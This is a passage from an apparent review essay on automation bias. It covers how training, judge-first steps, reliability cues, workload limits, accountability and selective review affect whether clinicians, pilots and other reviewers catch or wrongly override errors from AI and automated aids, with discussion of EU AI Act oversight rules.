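These averages understate the gap on the flawed cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap of 14 points in first-choice diagnoses becomes about 29 points on those cases. The doctors would then have diagnosed about 62% of those three cases correctly, compared with about 90% when the advice was right. Some of the correct diagnoses on the flawed cases may have come from doctors who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT.

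The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which probably raised some doctors' scores above what they would have achieved alone, so the gap between the groups probably overstates the harm done by the wrong advice. Since no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial can't show how much worse the wrong advice was than no advice.

The trial was open to both experienced doctors and newly qualified ones with provisional registration. Its abstract does not report scores by level of experience, and with 22 doctors in each group, any such comparison would be very imprecise.

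Qazi and colleagues conclude that even AI-trained physicians are vulnerable to wrong advice, and their results support this. But the results do not show whether the course helped, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Wrong advice lowered these doctors' scores by about 14 points. If it would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 28 points, the course halved the drop. If untrained doctors would also have lost 14 points, the course made no difference, and if they would have lost only 7, the course did harm, perhaps by making doctors too confident in their use of ChatGPT. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

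To estimate that effect, researchers would have to assign the course itself at random. Two related trials can't provide an estimate either, because they also enrolled only trained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* enrolled 72. In the second trial, physicians' scores rose by 7.6 points when they saw cues about the accuracy of the advice.

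Explanation alone will probably bring only modest benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If doctors are too ready to accept advice in general, lessons about language models address only part of the problem. The review also reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A reminder to be critical of ChatGPT does little for a doctor who doesn't know which disease fits the symptoms. Attempts to train people out of their biases have also had inconsistent results, according to the review.

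Specific information about how an aid fails may be more useful than a general warning. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an automated aid that gave either few or many false alarms. Those who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than the others did, and were about equally ready to report a mine with either version. Among those who didn't know the rate, it influenced how readily they reported mines themselves. A steady threshold for reporting mines is not necessarily the best one, but this suggests that people can use an error rate to keep the aid's tendencies separate from their own judgment.

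Some teachers now combine explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students hear a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then work through an exercise with a chatbot.

### Seeing the aid fail

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested whether trainees learn more from failures than from warnings. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students practise finding and managing faults in AutoCAMS by hand. On another day, the students learned to use an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

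For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenters asked them to write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The other half trained with an aid that detected every fault. All the students then worked for 100 minutes with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

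| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first silent fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. That is a large difference even for so small an experiment, and an exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.009. (Bahner and colleagues excluded one student for not following instructions, so two of the other 23 are missing from this comparison.)

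The difference had almost disappeared by the second silent fault. The students who had received only a warning had now experienced a missed alarm themselves, and most noticed the next one. They apparently learned as much from one failure on the job as the others had from two in training. The training was still valuable because students received it before the first failure that mattered.

In many jobs, people also can't count on learning from that first failure. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the software did not mark may hear about it years later or never.

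Seeing missed alarms had no measurable effect on commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. On average, both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings needed to check the aid's earlier diagnoses. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, and some students in the research group's later work did the same. An experiment with 23 people could easily miss a moderate effect, but these results don't suggest one.

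An earlier experiment by the same group, in which trainees encountered wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms, had the opposite pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, these trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that it could fail. But they did not look at the system more often while no alarm was showing, as they would have needed to do to notice a missed alarm.

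### How narrowly the lesson transfers

The students' conclusion was reasonable. In the experiment with missed alarms, every diagnosis during training was correct, so the students had reason to distrust the alarm but not the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable that people can distinguish an aid's functions, because someone who distrusted the whole aid after one kind of failure would waste effort checking the parts that work. However, a course may protect people only against the kinds of failure it includes.

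Someone training radiologists to use detection software would therefore need examples of harmless spots that it marks and of cancers that it misses. The missed cancers are easy to leave out because the software produces nothing to discuss, but they can seriously mislead readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had its help. Training that covered only false marks would probably have helped them little.

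The Berlin experiments compared only alarms with diagnoses, so they don't show how far a lesson from one failure applies to other failures of the same kind. For example, a radiologist who has seen the software miss a cancer in dense breast tissue may or may not become more careful with other images.

These results only partly support the pessimistic view of training in the 2010 review. Training did not eliminate automation bias, since 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked the next one, and most of them followed the wrong diagnosis. But experiencing missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors at the first silent fault, and in the group's 2012 study, students who had once seen a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow the next one. The review's statement is therefore too strong if it means that training makes no difference. The evidence better supports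 pessimism about instructions, because all the Berlin students had heard the warning to check, and four-fifths of those who received only the warning overlooked the first silent fault.

In both studies, the test came within hours of the failure. A hospital or airline needs the effect to last until the next real failure, which may be months away. Two missed alarms in ten faults is also far more than a working aid should produce, so trainees might overestimate how often it fails. That does little harm in AutoCAMS, where checks are quick and conclusive, but a radiologist with the same suspicion might start to override correct outputs. Trainers could reduce that risk by telling trainees the aid's real error rate, as the researchers did in the mine-search experiment.

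### Practising without the aid

Seeing automation fail during training teaches people when to check it, but checking helps only those who can recognise the right answer. Aviation regulators have long worried that pilots lose the ability to fly without automation, and their remedy is regular manual flying.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert about manual flying skills. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* quotes its reasons. Flight data had shown "an increase in manual handling errors", and the FAA thought continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into an undesired state. The increase in errors was a reason for concern, but on its own it doesn't show that automation caused it or that more manual flying would reverse it.

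The FAA suggested that pilots practise when their workload is low, and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. It also asked airlines to make sure every pilot gets the opportunity, because those who fly with extra crew, as on long flights, may have few chances. Practice in quiet conditions is safe, but pilots need a simulator to rehearse the busy moments when a failure would be hardest to manage.

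In later guidance, the FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night or always doing so in good daytime weather, because the captain should weigh the circumstances. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA encourages regular practice but doesn't say how often pilots need it. To find out, researchers would have to assign pilots different amounts of practice and test them without automation some months later.

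A comparison of airline first officers suggests that practice matters. A document from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, quotes a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which first officers on the Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty with manual flying than those on the A320. The A340 is a long-haul aircraft, so its pilots make fewer take-offs and landings. Haslbeck and Hoermann also link the difference to time since flight school. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to the two aircraft, so the comparison can't show how much extra practice would have helped the A340 pilots.

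What people practise matters as well as how often. An FAA working group cites the finding by Casner and colleagues that pilots' thinking skills erode quickly without practice. A pilot who flies a routine approach by hand on a clear day practises handling the aircraft, but may get little practice in working out which instrument is wrong. For the same reason, a reviewer's unaided sessions should include the difficult part of the job, searching for evidence and interpreting it.

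Pilots may not practise manual flying even when regulators encourage it. According to ICAO, the airlines' trade association surveyed pilots about why many were reluctant or unable to fly manually. EASA, the European regulator, published its advice in a bulletin that is explicitly not mandatory. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* asked airlines and other operators what they had done about the agency's recommendations. Their answers could show whether policies had changed, but not whether pilots had become better at flying.

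Medicine has similar proposals but less experience with them. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, and says the usefulness of such audits as a safety measure still needs testing. An audit could detect, but not by itself prevent, a decline like the one reported among the Polish endoscopists.

Tsim and colleagues propose that medical trainees reserve some tasks for themselves and their human teachers. They divide a trainee's work into four zones. In the "Substitute" zone, AI does a task the trainee can't yet do or check. In the "Complement" zone, a skilled trainee and the AI each contribute something the other lacks. In the "Aid" zone, AI supports trainees who remain in charge of the reasoning. The "Non-Negotiable" zone excludes AI because the task needs human judgment, for instance about ethics, or because trainees would lose too much by not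 learning it.

The scheme's predictions still need testing. It also depends on trainees judging what they can already do, and Tsim and colleagues cite evidence that they do this badly. In a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, 95–98% overestimated their own performance. Supervisors may therefore have to choose which tasks trainees do without AI.

Unaided practice on real patients can also harm them when the aid is good. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with detection software and in 40.4% without it. At those rates, an endoscopist who saw ten patients in a day without the software would send home one or two with an adenoma that it would have helped to find. The software mainly helped to find small adenomas, so the harm would be less than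 this estimate suggests.

Endoscopists could practise on recorded examinations without putting patients at risk, though this would not exercise their skill in steering the instrument. The radiation planners who had begun to make one plan a week by hand have an easier solution, because they can compare their plan with the software's before treatment and learn from the differences.

### Practising with feedback on every decision

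Unaided work keeps a skill in use, but people may repeat their mistakes if nobody points them out. Psychologists, following Anders Ericsson, use the term deliberate practice for training that targets a particular weakness. The learner works on tasks slightly beyond their present ability, gets prompt feedback, and tries again. Ordinary experience seldom has these features, because people spend most of the working day on things they can already do.

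This is especially true of reviewing, because a good aid rarely makes errors and a radiologist may never learn about the ones she missed. A training session can put ten errors into 40 cases and show the reviewer every one. The table describes such a session for an experienced reviewer, built from old cases in which later tests have confirmed the right answer.

| Step | What the reviewer does | What supports it |
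|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Records an answer and a confidence rating before seeing any advice | Researchers have used this step to measure reliance on aids, not as training |
| See the advice | Looks at the aid's output, which is wrong in 10 of the 40 cases | The Berlin experiments tested exposure to failures, with benefits for the kind of failure shown |
| Decide | Keeps or changes the answer and notes the evidence that settled it | Proposal |
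| Learn the truth | Sees the confirmed answer immediately | Indirect and mixed evidence |
| Review the results | Counts catches and false overrides, then practises on new cases like those that went wrong | Proposal, based on deliberate practice |

The errors shown in training should include every kind that the aid makes, because the students in Berlin became careful only about the kind they had seen. Training should also include many cases in which the aid is right, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

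Recording a first answer helps the reviewer see why a decision went wrong. Suppose an experienced radiologist gets these results (the numbers are illustrative).

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Right | Right | Right | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |

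She caught five of the aid's ten errors (*d* = 0.5) and ended with a wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where the aid was right (*f* = 0.13). Her first answers were right in 32 cases and her final answers in 31, so the aid did not improve her accuracy overall.

Only two of her nine final mistakes came from giving up a right answer. A lecture on automation bias would address those two, but it might make her reject good advice more often, which caused four of the other mistakes. To avoid those four, she needs to study what the aid detected and she missed. She and the aid were both wrong in the remaining three cases, so she also needs to learn more about the disease. A less experienced reader would probably make more mistakes of this last kind and should spend more time studying the subject.

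These results are useful as feedback but too imprecise for ranking staff. A catch rate of five out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The session also contains far more errors than normal work, which may make reviewers quicker to override. If the radiologist kept the same *d* and *f* with an aid that is right 95% of the time, her final accuracy would be about 85%, well below the aid's. A trainer should show her this calculation, because otherwise she might take pride in her five catches and override even more at work.

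The confidence rating lets reviewers check whether they are right more often when they feel sure. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who had no explanations, and left their confidence unrelated to whether they were right. They also cite a study of 80 student teams in patient simulations, where the teams' diagnostic accuracy ranged from 23% to 74% and the students' confidence from 71% to 86%. Discussion within a team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it, so talking a case over with colleagues does not replace learning the confirmed answer.

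There is little evidence that feedback improves how people review automated advice. The programmers who supervised a coding agent caught more defects after seeing how well their first solutions had worked, but all of them got this feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The Berlin students who experienced missed alarms were also told how many faults they had found, so that experiment can't separate the effect of the missed alarms from that of the feedback.

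*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports a less encouraging experiment, in which people received immediate feedback on how well they performed with an aid whose reliability changed as they worked. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start, then fell in both groups and did not follow the later changes in reliability. People who hear only how well they did may not work out how much of the result was due to the aid. Feedback on each decision to accept or override the aid's advice might make this clearer, but the experiment did not test that.

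A hospital could test the whole session by randomly assigning some reviewers to it and having the others read the same number of old cases without advice or answers. Some months later, it could compare how the two groups handle errors planted in their normal work and how often they change correct outputs.

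## How organisations can keep reviewers able to disagree

A well-trained reviewer may approve a wrong output if the software shows its answer first, the queue is long, or a supervisor treats overrides as disobedience. Employers control these conditions. To challenge a confident output, a reviewer needs an independent view of the case, evidence that did not come from the system, time to examine it, authority to act on it, and some protection if the override is wrong. Researchers have tested ways to secure an independent view much more thoroughly than ways to protect reviewers who override the system.

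### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest way to get an independent view is to hide the advice until the reviewer has recorded an answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking when someone is making a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

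In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people recruited online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

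| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the catch rate, although people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made less use of correct advice. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the advice was correct, people still got the ingredient wrong 33% of the time with a forcing step and 28% without one. At those rates, forcing steps would lower overall accuracy if the aid were right more than about 80% of the time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes this trade-off between catching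 wrong advice and using correct advice.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who caught more of the AI's errors tended to like and trust it less. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. This was true of the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, but both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

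These participants were not experts, and forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

In *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, chance could explain these differences. If they are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and in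 this experiment it was wrong on 6% of all findings.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. An early commitment can protect a right answer but also make a wrong one harder to give up.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system gave an assessment that contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged before seeing the assessment, 66% (49 of 74) were right, compared with 37% (28 of 76) of those who judged afterwards. But once the first group had seen it and could revise their answers, only 43% of them were right. Few adopted the AI's verdict outright. The counts imply that 32 of the 74 settled on a "medium" probability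 of guilt, apparently as a compromise.

Recording a first answer therefore does not guarantee that the reviewer will stand by it. An employer could also use the record to identify changed answers, then ask the reviewer what evidence persuaded them or send the case to a colleague. These experiments did not test either step.

Judging a case before seeing the aid's advice helps less when the aid is very good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing the AI's. The three-point difference between the final scores could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval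 1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so the trial mainly tested how well physicians use good advice.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's opinion was not always independent. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case before considering them, but the transcripts suggested that their answers sometimes influenced its analysis. Physicians could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and were more likely to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. Software that asks for a first answer should therefore hide it from the model.

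Patients may prefer doctors to form their own judgment before consulting AI. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making an independent assessment.

The main drawback is the extra time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first added about a minute per case, or 92 seconds when physicians who had not followed the instructions were excluded. At 92 seconds each, 30 cases would take 46 minutes longer. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, doubts that such steps will survive in workplaces that reward speed. Researchers have mostly tested them in single sessions, and de Jong warns that people may learn to click through them, as they do with repeated warnings. An employer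 could limit that risk by reserving the steps for cases where the aid often fails or a mistake would be serious.

### Evidence from outside the system

Many systems explain their recommendations, but these explanations are not independent evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies of 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A hospital could make checking easier for clinicians by putting the original scan, earlier test results or the relevant passage of the notes next to the recommendation.

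Easy access to accurate information is not always enough to make people disagree with an automated aid. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes 80 students who did a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid. The aid's users knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate. On average, they still followed 3.92 of the six instructions that those instruments contradicted. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18.

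Too much faith in the aid does not explain this, since its users estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also had to keep a symbol on a moving target throughout, which may have left them little attention for the gauges. Even so, they responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without an aid, so the aid did more good than harm.

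In such work, employers may need to design the job so that reviewers have to deal with the evidence themselves. In Allegheny County, for example, child-welfare screeners had to deal with the caller's report whatever the risk score was.

### Warning reviewers when the aid may be wrong

Software can also flag outputs that deserve more scrutiny. The research group that tested AI-trained physicians in Pakistan ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians evaluated six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation.

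Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the improvement came from the three flawed cases, scores on each of them rose by about 15 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The ratings were the average confidence of three language models, listed in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A model from the same family as GPT-5.1 wrote the advice, so the ratings were not fully independent of it. Under the registered plan, a recommendation was red if average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

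The average improvement does not reveal what physicians did when the cue was wrong. A green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light, because it gives the reviewer a second reason to stop checking. If the cue flags a share *h* of the aid's errors, the catch rate is

*d* = *h* × *d*(flagged) + (1 − *h*) × *d*(unflagged).

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors without a cue. With a cue, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors the cue flags but only 30% of those it misses. If the cue flags 90% of errors, the overall catch rate rises to 75%. If it flags half, the rate falls to 55%, and the hospital would do better without it. In this example, the cue has to flag more than 60% of errors to help. It must also not flag too many correct outputs, because that would raise the false override rate.

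Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well such cues would work in practice. Three models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation. They are less likely to flag a mistake that they would have made themselves, and models trained on similar material may make many of the same mistakes. Before using a cue, a hospital should test it on errors that the aid made in real cases and report reviewers' catch rate separately for flagged and unflagged errors.

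### Caseloads, breaks and rosters

Reviewers need time to use any of this help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. On average, their final estimate was about halfway between their first estimate and the AI's, and the advice influenced them whether it made their estimate better or worse. Time pressure made the errors from following wrong advice larger, but it did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often.

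An employer can base a caseload limit on how long a proper check takes. In the earlier example, a reviewer with six hours a day for six-minute checks can handle 60 outputs. If 80 arrive, the employer has to find more reviewers or decide which outputs go unread. Without a limit, each reviewer has to deal with the excess alone, probably by hurrying. The evidence for caseload limits is mostly indirect, from experiments on competing tasks and from the software company where human review declined as output doubled.

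Employers who shorten shifts without adding staff may gain nothing. Landrigan and colleagues (2020) compared two rosters for trainee doctors in six US paediatric intensive care units. The trainees made more serious errors on the roster without shifts of 24 hours or more, but each trainee also had more patients on that roster, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7. The increase in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients. The trial did not involve decision aids, but its finding about workload should apply to reviewers too.

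Breaks make the most sense in continuous monitoring, where people detect fewer signals as time passes. European aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Radiologists and programmers have more control over their pace, so a fixed limit may help them less. For night work, organisations could put a second reviewer on call and specify which disagreements go to that person, since tired staff may not know when they need help.

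### Authority and blame

Hart's patient got a different treatment only because a physician happened to overhear the argument. A hospital could name a doctor for nurses to call in such cases, and let the nurses pause a recommended treatment until that doctor answers. Where delay is dangerous, the hospital also needs to decide in advance what happens while they wait.

Employers often hold reviewers accountable for the result to encourage checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid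 that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed this difference.

Imposing accountability on professional pilots, however, had no significant effect in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

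Accountability can also discourage disagreement if reviewers expect more blame for a wrong override than for following wrong advice. Suppose that a reviewer thinks the aid is wrong with probability *q*, and that the blame would be *B*(override) for a mistaken override and *B*(follow) for a mistaken acceptance. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would override when

*q* > *B*(override) / (*B*(override) + *B*(follow)).

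If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as mistakenly following the aid, the reviewer will override only when the aid is at least 75% likely to be wrong. If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, the right threshold is 50%.

*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* describes how this could happen in psychiatry. Clinicians remain legally responsible for their decisions, but may give the system's output more weight because they worry about having to defend those decisions. The article notes that there is little direct evidence from psychiatry.

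A hospital can make the risks of overriding and accepting more equal for reviewers by judging an override on the evidence the reviewer had at the time, and by investigating harmful acceptances as thoroughly as harmful overrides. These accountability experiments did not test protection from blame, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Protection should not cover reviewers who override without looking at the evidence.

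### Planted errors and override counts

Many organisations count how often reviewers override the system because their software already records it, but the count is hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. They see this as a sign of excessive compliance, since only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. But the 3.2% covers all of the system's ratings, and if most of those were low and reasonable, officials could have had good reason to agree with nearly all of them.

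The table shows three imaginary reviewers, each checking 1,000 outputs from an aid that is right 95% of the time.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 49 | 96.1% |
| Suspicious | 20% | 6% | 67 | 90.3% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 95.0% |

A manager needs both the catch rate and the false override rate to recognise the careful reviewer. One who rewards overrides will prefer the suspicious reviewer, who does the most damage, and one who treats overrides as a problem will prefer the reviewer who never checks.

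An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch errors in live work by planting some. Airport security has long used a similar method called threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. A hospital could occasionally show a reviewer a wrong recommendation for an old case whose outcome it knows. This would also give the reviewer some experience of the aid failing and make the errors they see slightly less rare.

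Planted errors must never reach a patient's record, and staff should know that the hospital uses them, even if they don't know when. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases by some irrelevant feature. Because results accumulate slowly, each reviewer's catch rate is uncertain. If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%. The results are more useful for comparing departments, or the same department before and after a change, than for ranking individuals.

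To estimate the false override rate, experts can re-examine a sample of overrides without knowing who made them or what the aid recommended. They should also re-examine some accepted outputs, which would reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### What European law requires

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe human oversight as a regulatory expectation for clinical AI. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the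 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so guidance that gives only the original dates may be outdated.

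Article 14 covers several of the conditions for disagreement, especially authority. It does not set a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could therefore train its staff, install an override button and still give them too little time to use it well, although a regulator might ask whether the oversight was effective.

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that rules require of them. Such rules can then make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the person who was supposed to catch them. Green wants institutions to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

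The evidence supports Green's demand better than the broadest version of the criticism. Many reviewers follow wrong advice, but the extent of the problem varies greatly with the people and the task, so reviewers can sometimes do the job the law gives them. An organisation can measure whether a particular group of reviewers can do it with a particular system.

### When review lowers accuracy

The accuracy rule implies that as aids improve, even competent reviewers may start to make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). Teams tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person and to gain accuracy when the person was better.

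*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a well-known trial from late 2023, in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models are now much better, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show that people making the final decision may gain little from a more accurate model.

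Physicians did better in the later trial by Everett and colleagues, where the system compared its opinion with theirs and commented on the differences. They scored 82% to 85% with its help, and the AI alone scored slightly but not significantly higher. Better design had apparently helped physicians match the model but not outperform it.

Strong and colleagues' review seems more encouraging, since 76 of 87 comparisons favoured people with AI over people without it. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' result, because people can do better with an aid than without it and still do worse than the aid alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams of clinicians and AI seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

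These comparisons may still undervalue reviewers. Written cases contain only the facts someone chose to record, so a reviewer can't notice a catheter that nobody mentioned. The cases usually come from the conditions the aid was built for, whereas a reviewer at work may notice that a software update or a faulty data feed has made the aid unreliable. Average scores don't reflect how harmful each error is. Reviewers can also explain a decision to patients and reconsider it.

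None of this justifies checking everything. A hospital that still reviews every case because it believes its reviewers catch dangerous errors should be able to show evidence that they do.

### Reviewing selectively

An organisation can instead send people the cases where they are most likely to improve on the aid. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 cases and is right on 99.5% of the 800 routine ones and 87% of the 200 difficult ones, or 97% overall. In both groups, the reviewer catches 60% of the aid's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs.

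| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 18 | 19.4 | 96.9% |
| Review the difficult cases | 200 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 98.2% |

Reviewing every case slightly lowers accuracy, while reviewing a fifth of them removes about 40% of the errors. Reviewing fewer cases also gives the reviewer five times as long for each one, which could raise the catch rate further. Of the outputs the reviewer sees, 13% are wrong instead of 3%, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

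All of this depends on sorting the cases well. If the aid is often confidently wrong, its confidence is a poor basis for sorting, so the organisation should also use facts that predict failure, such as an unusual patient group or missing data. Some decisions may need review however accurate the aid is, because a mistake would do so much harm.

The Swedish breast-screening trial used a version of this policy, keeping the second radiologist only for the riskiest tenth of examinations. Its results were good, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The same review describes a system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the trial's targets.

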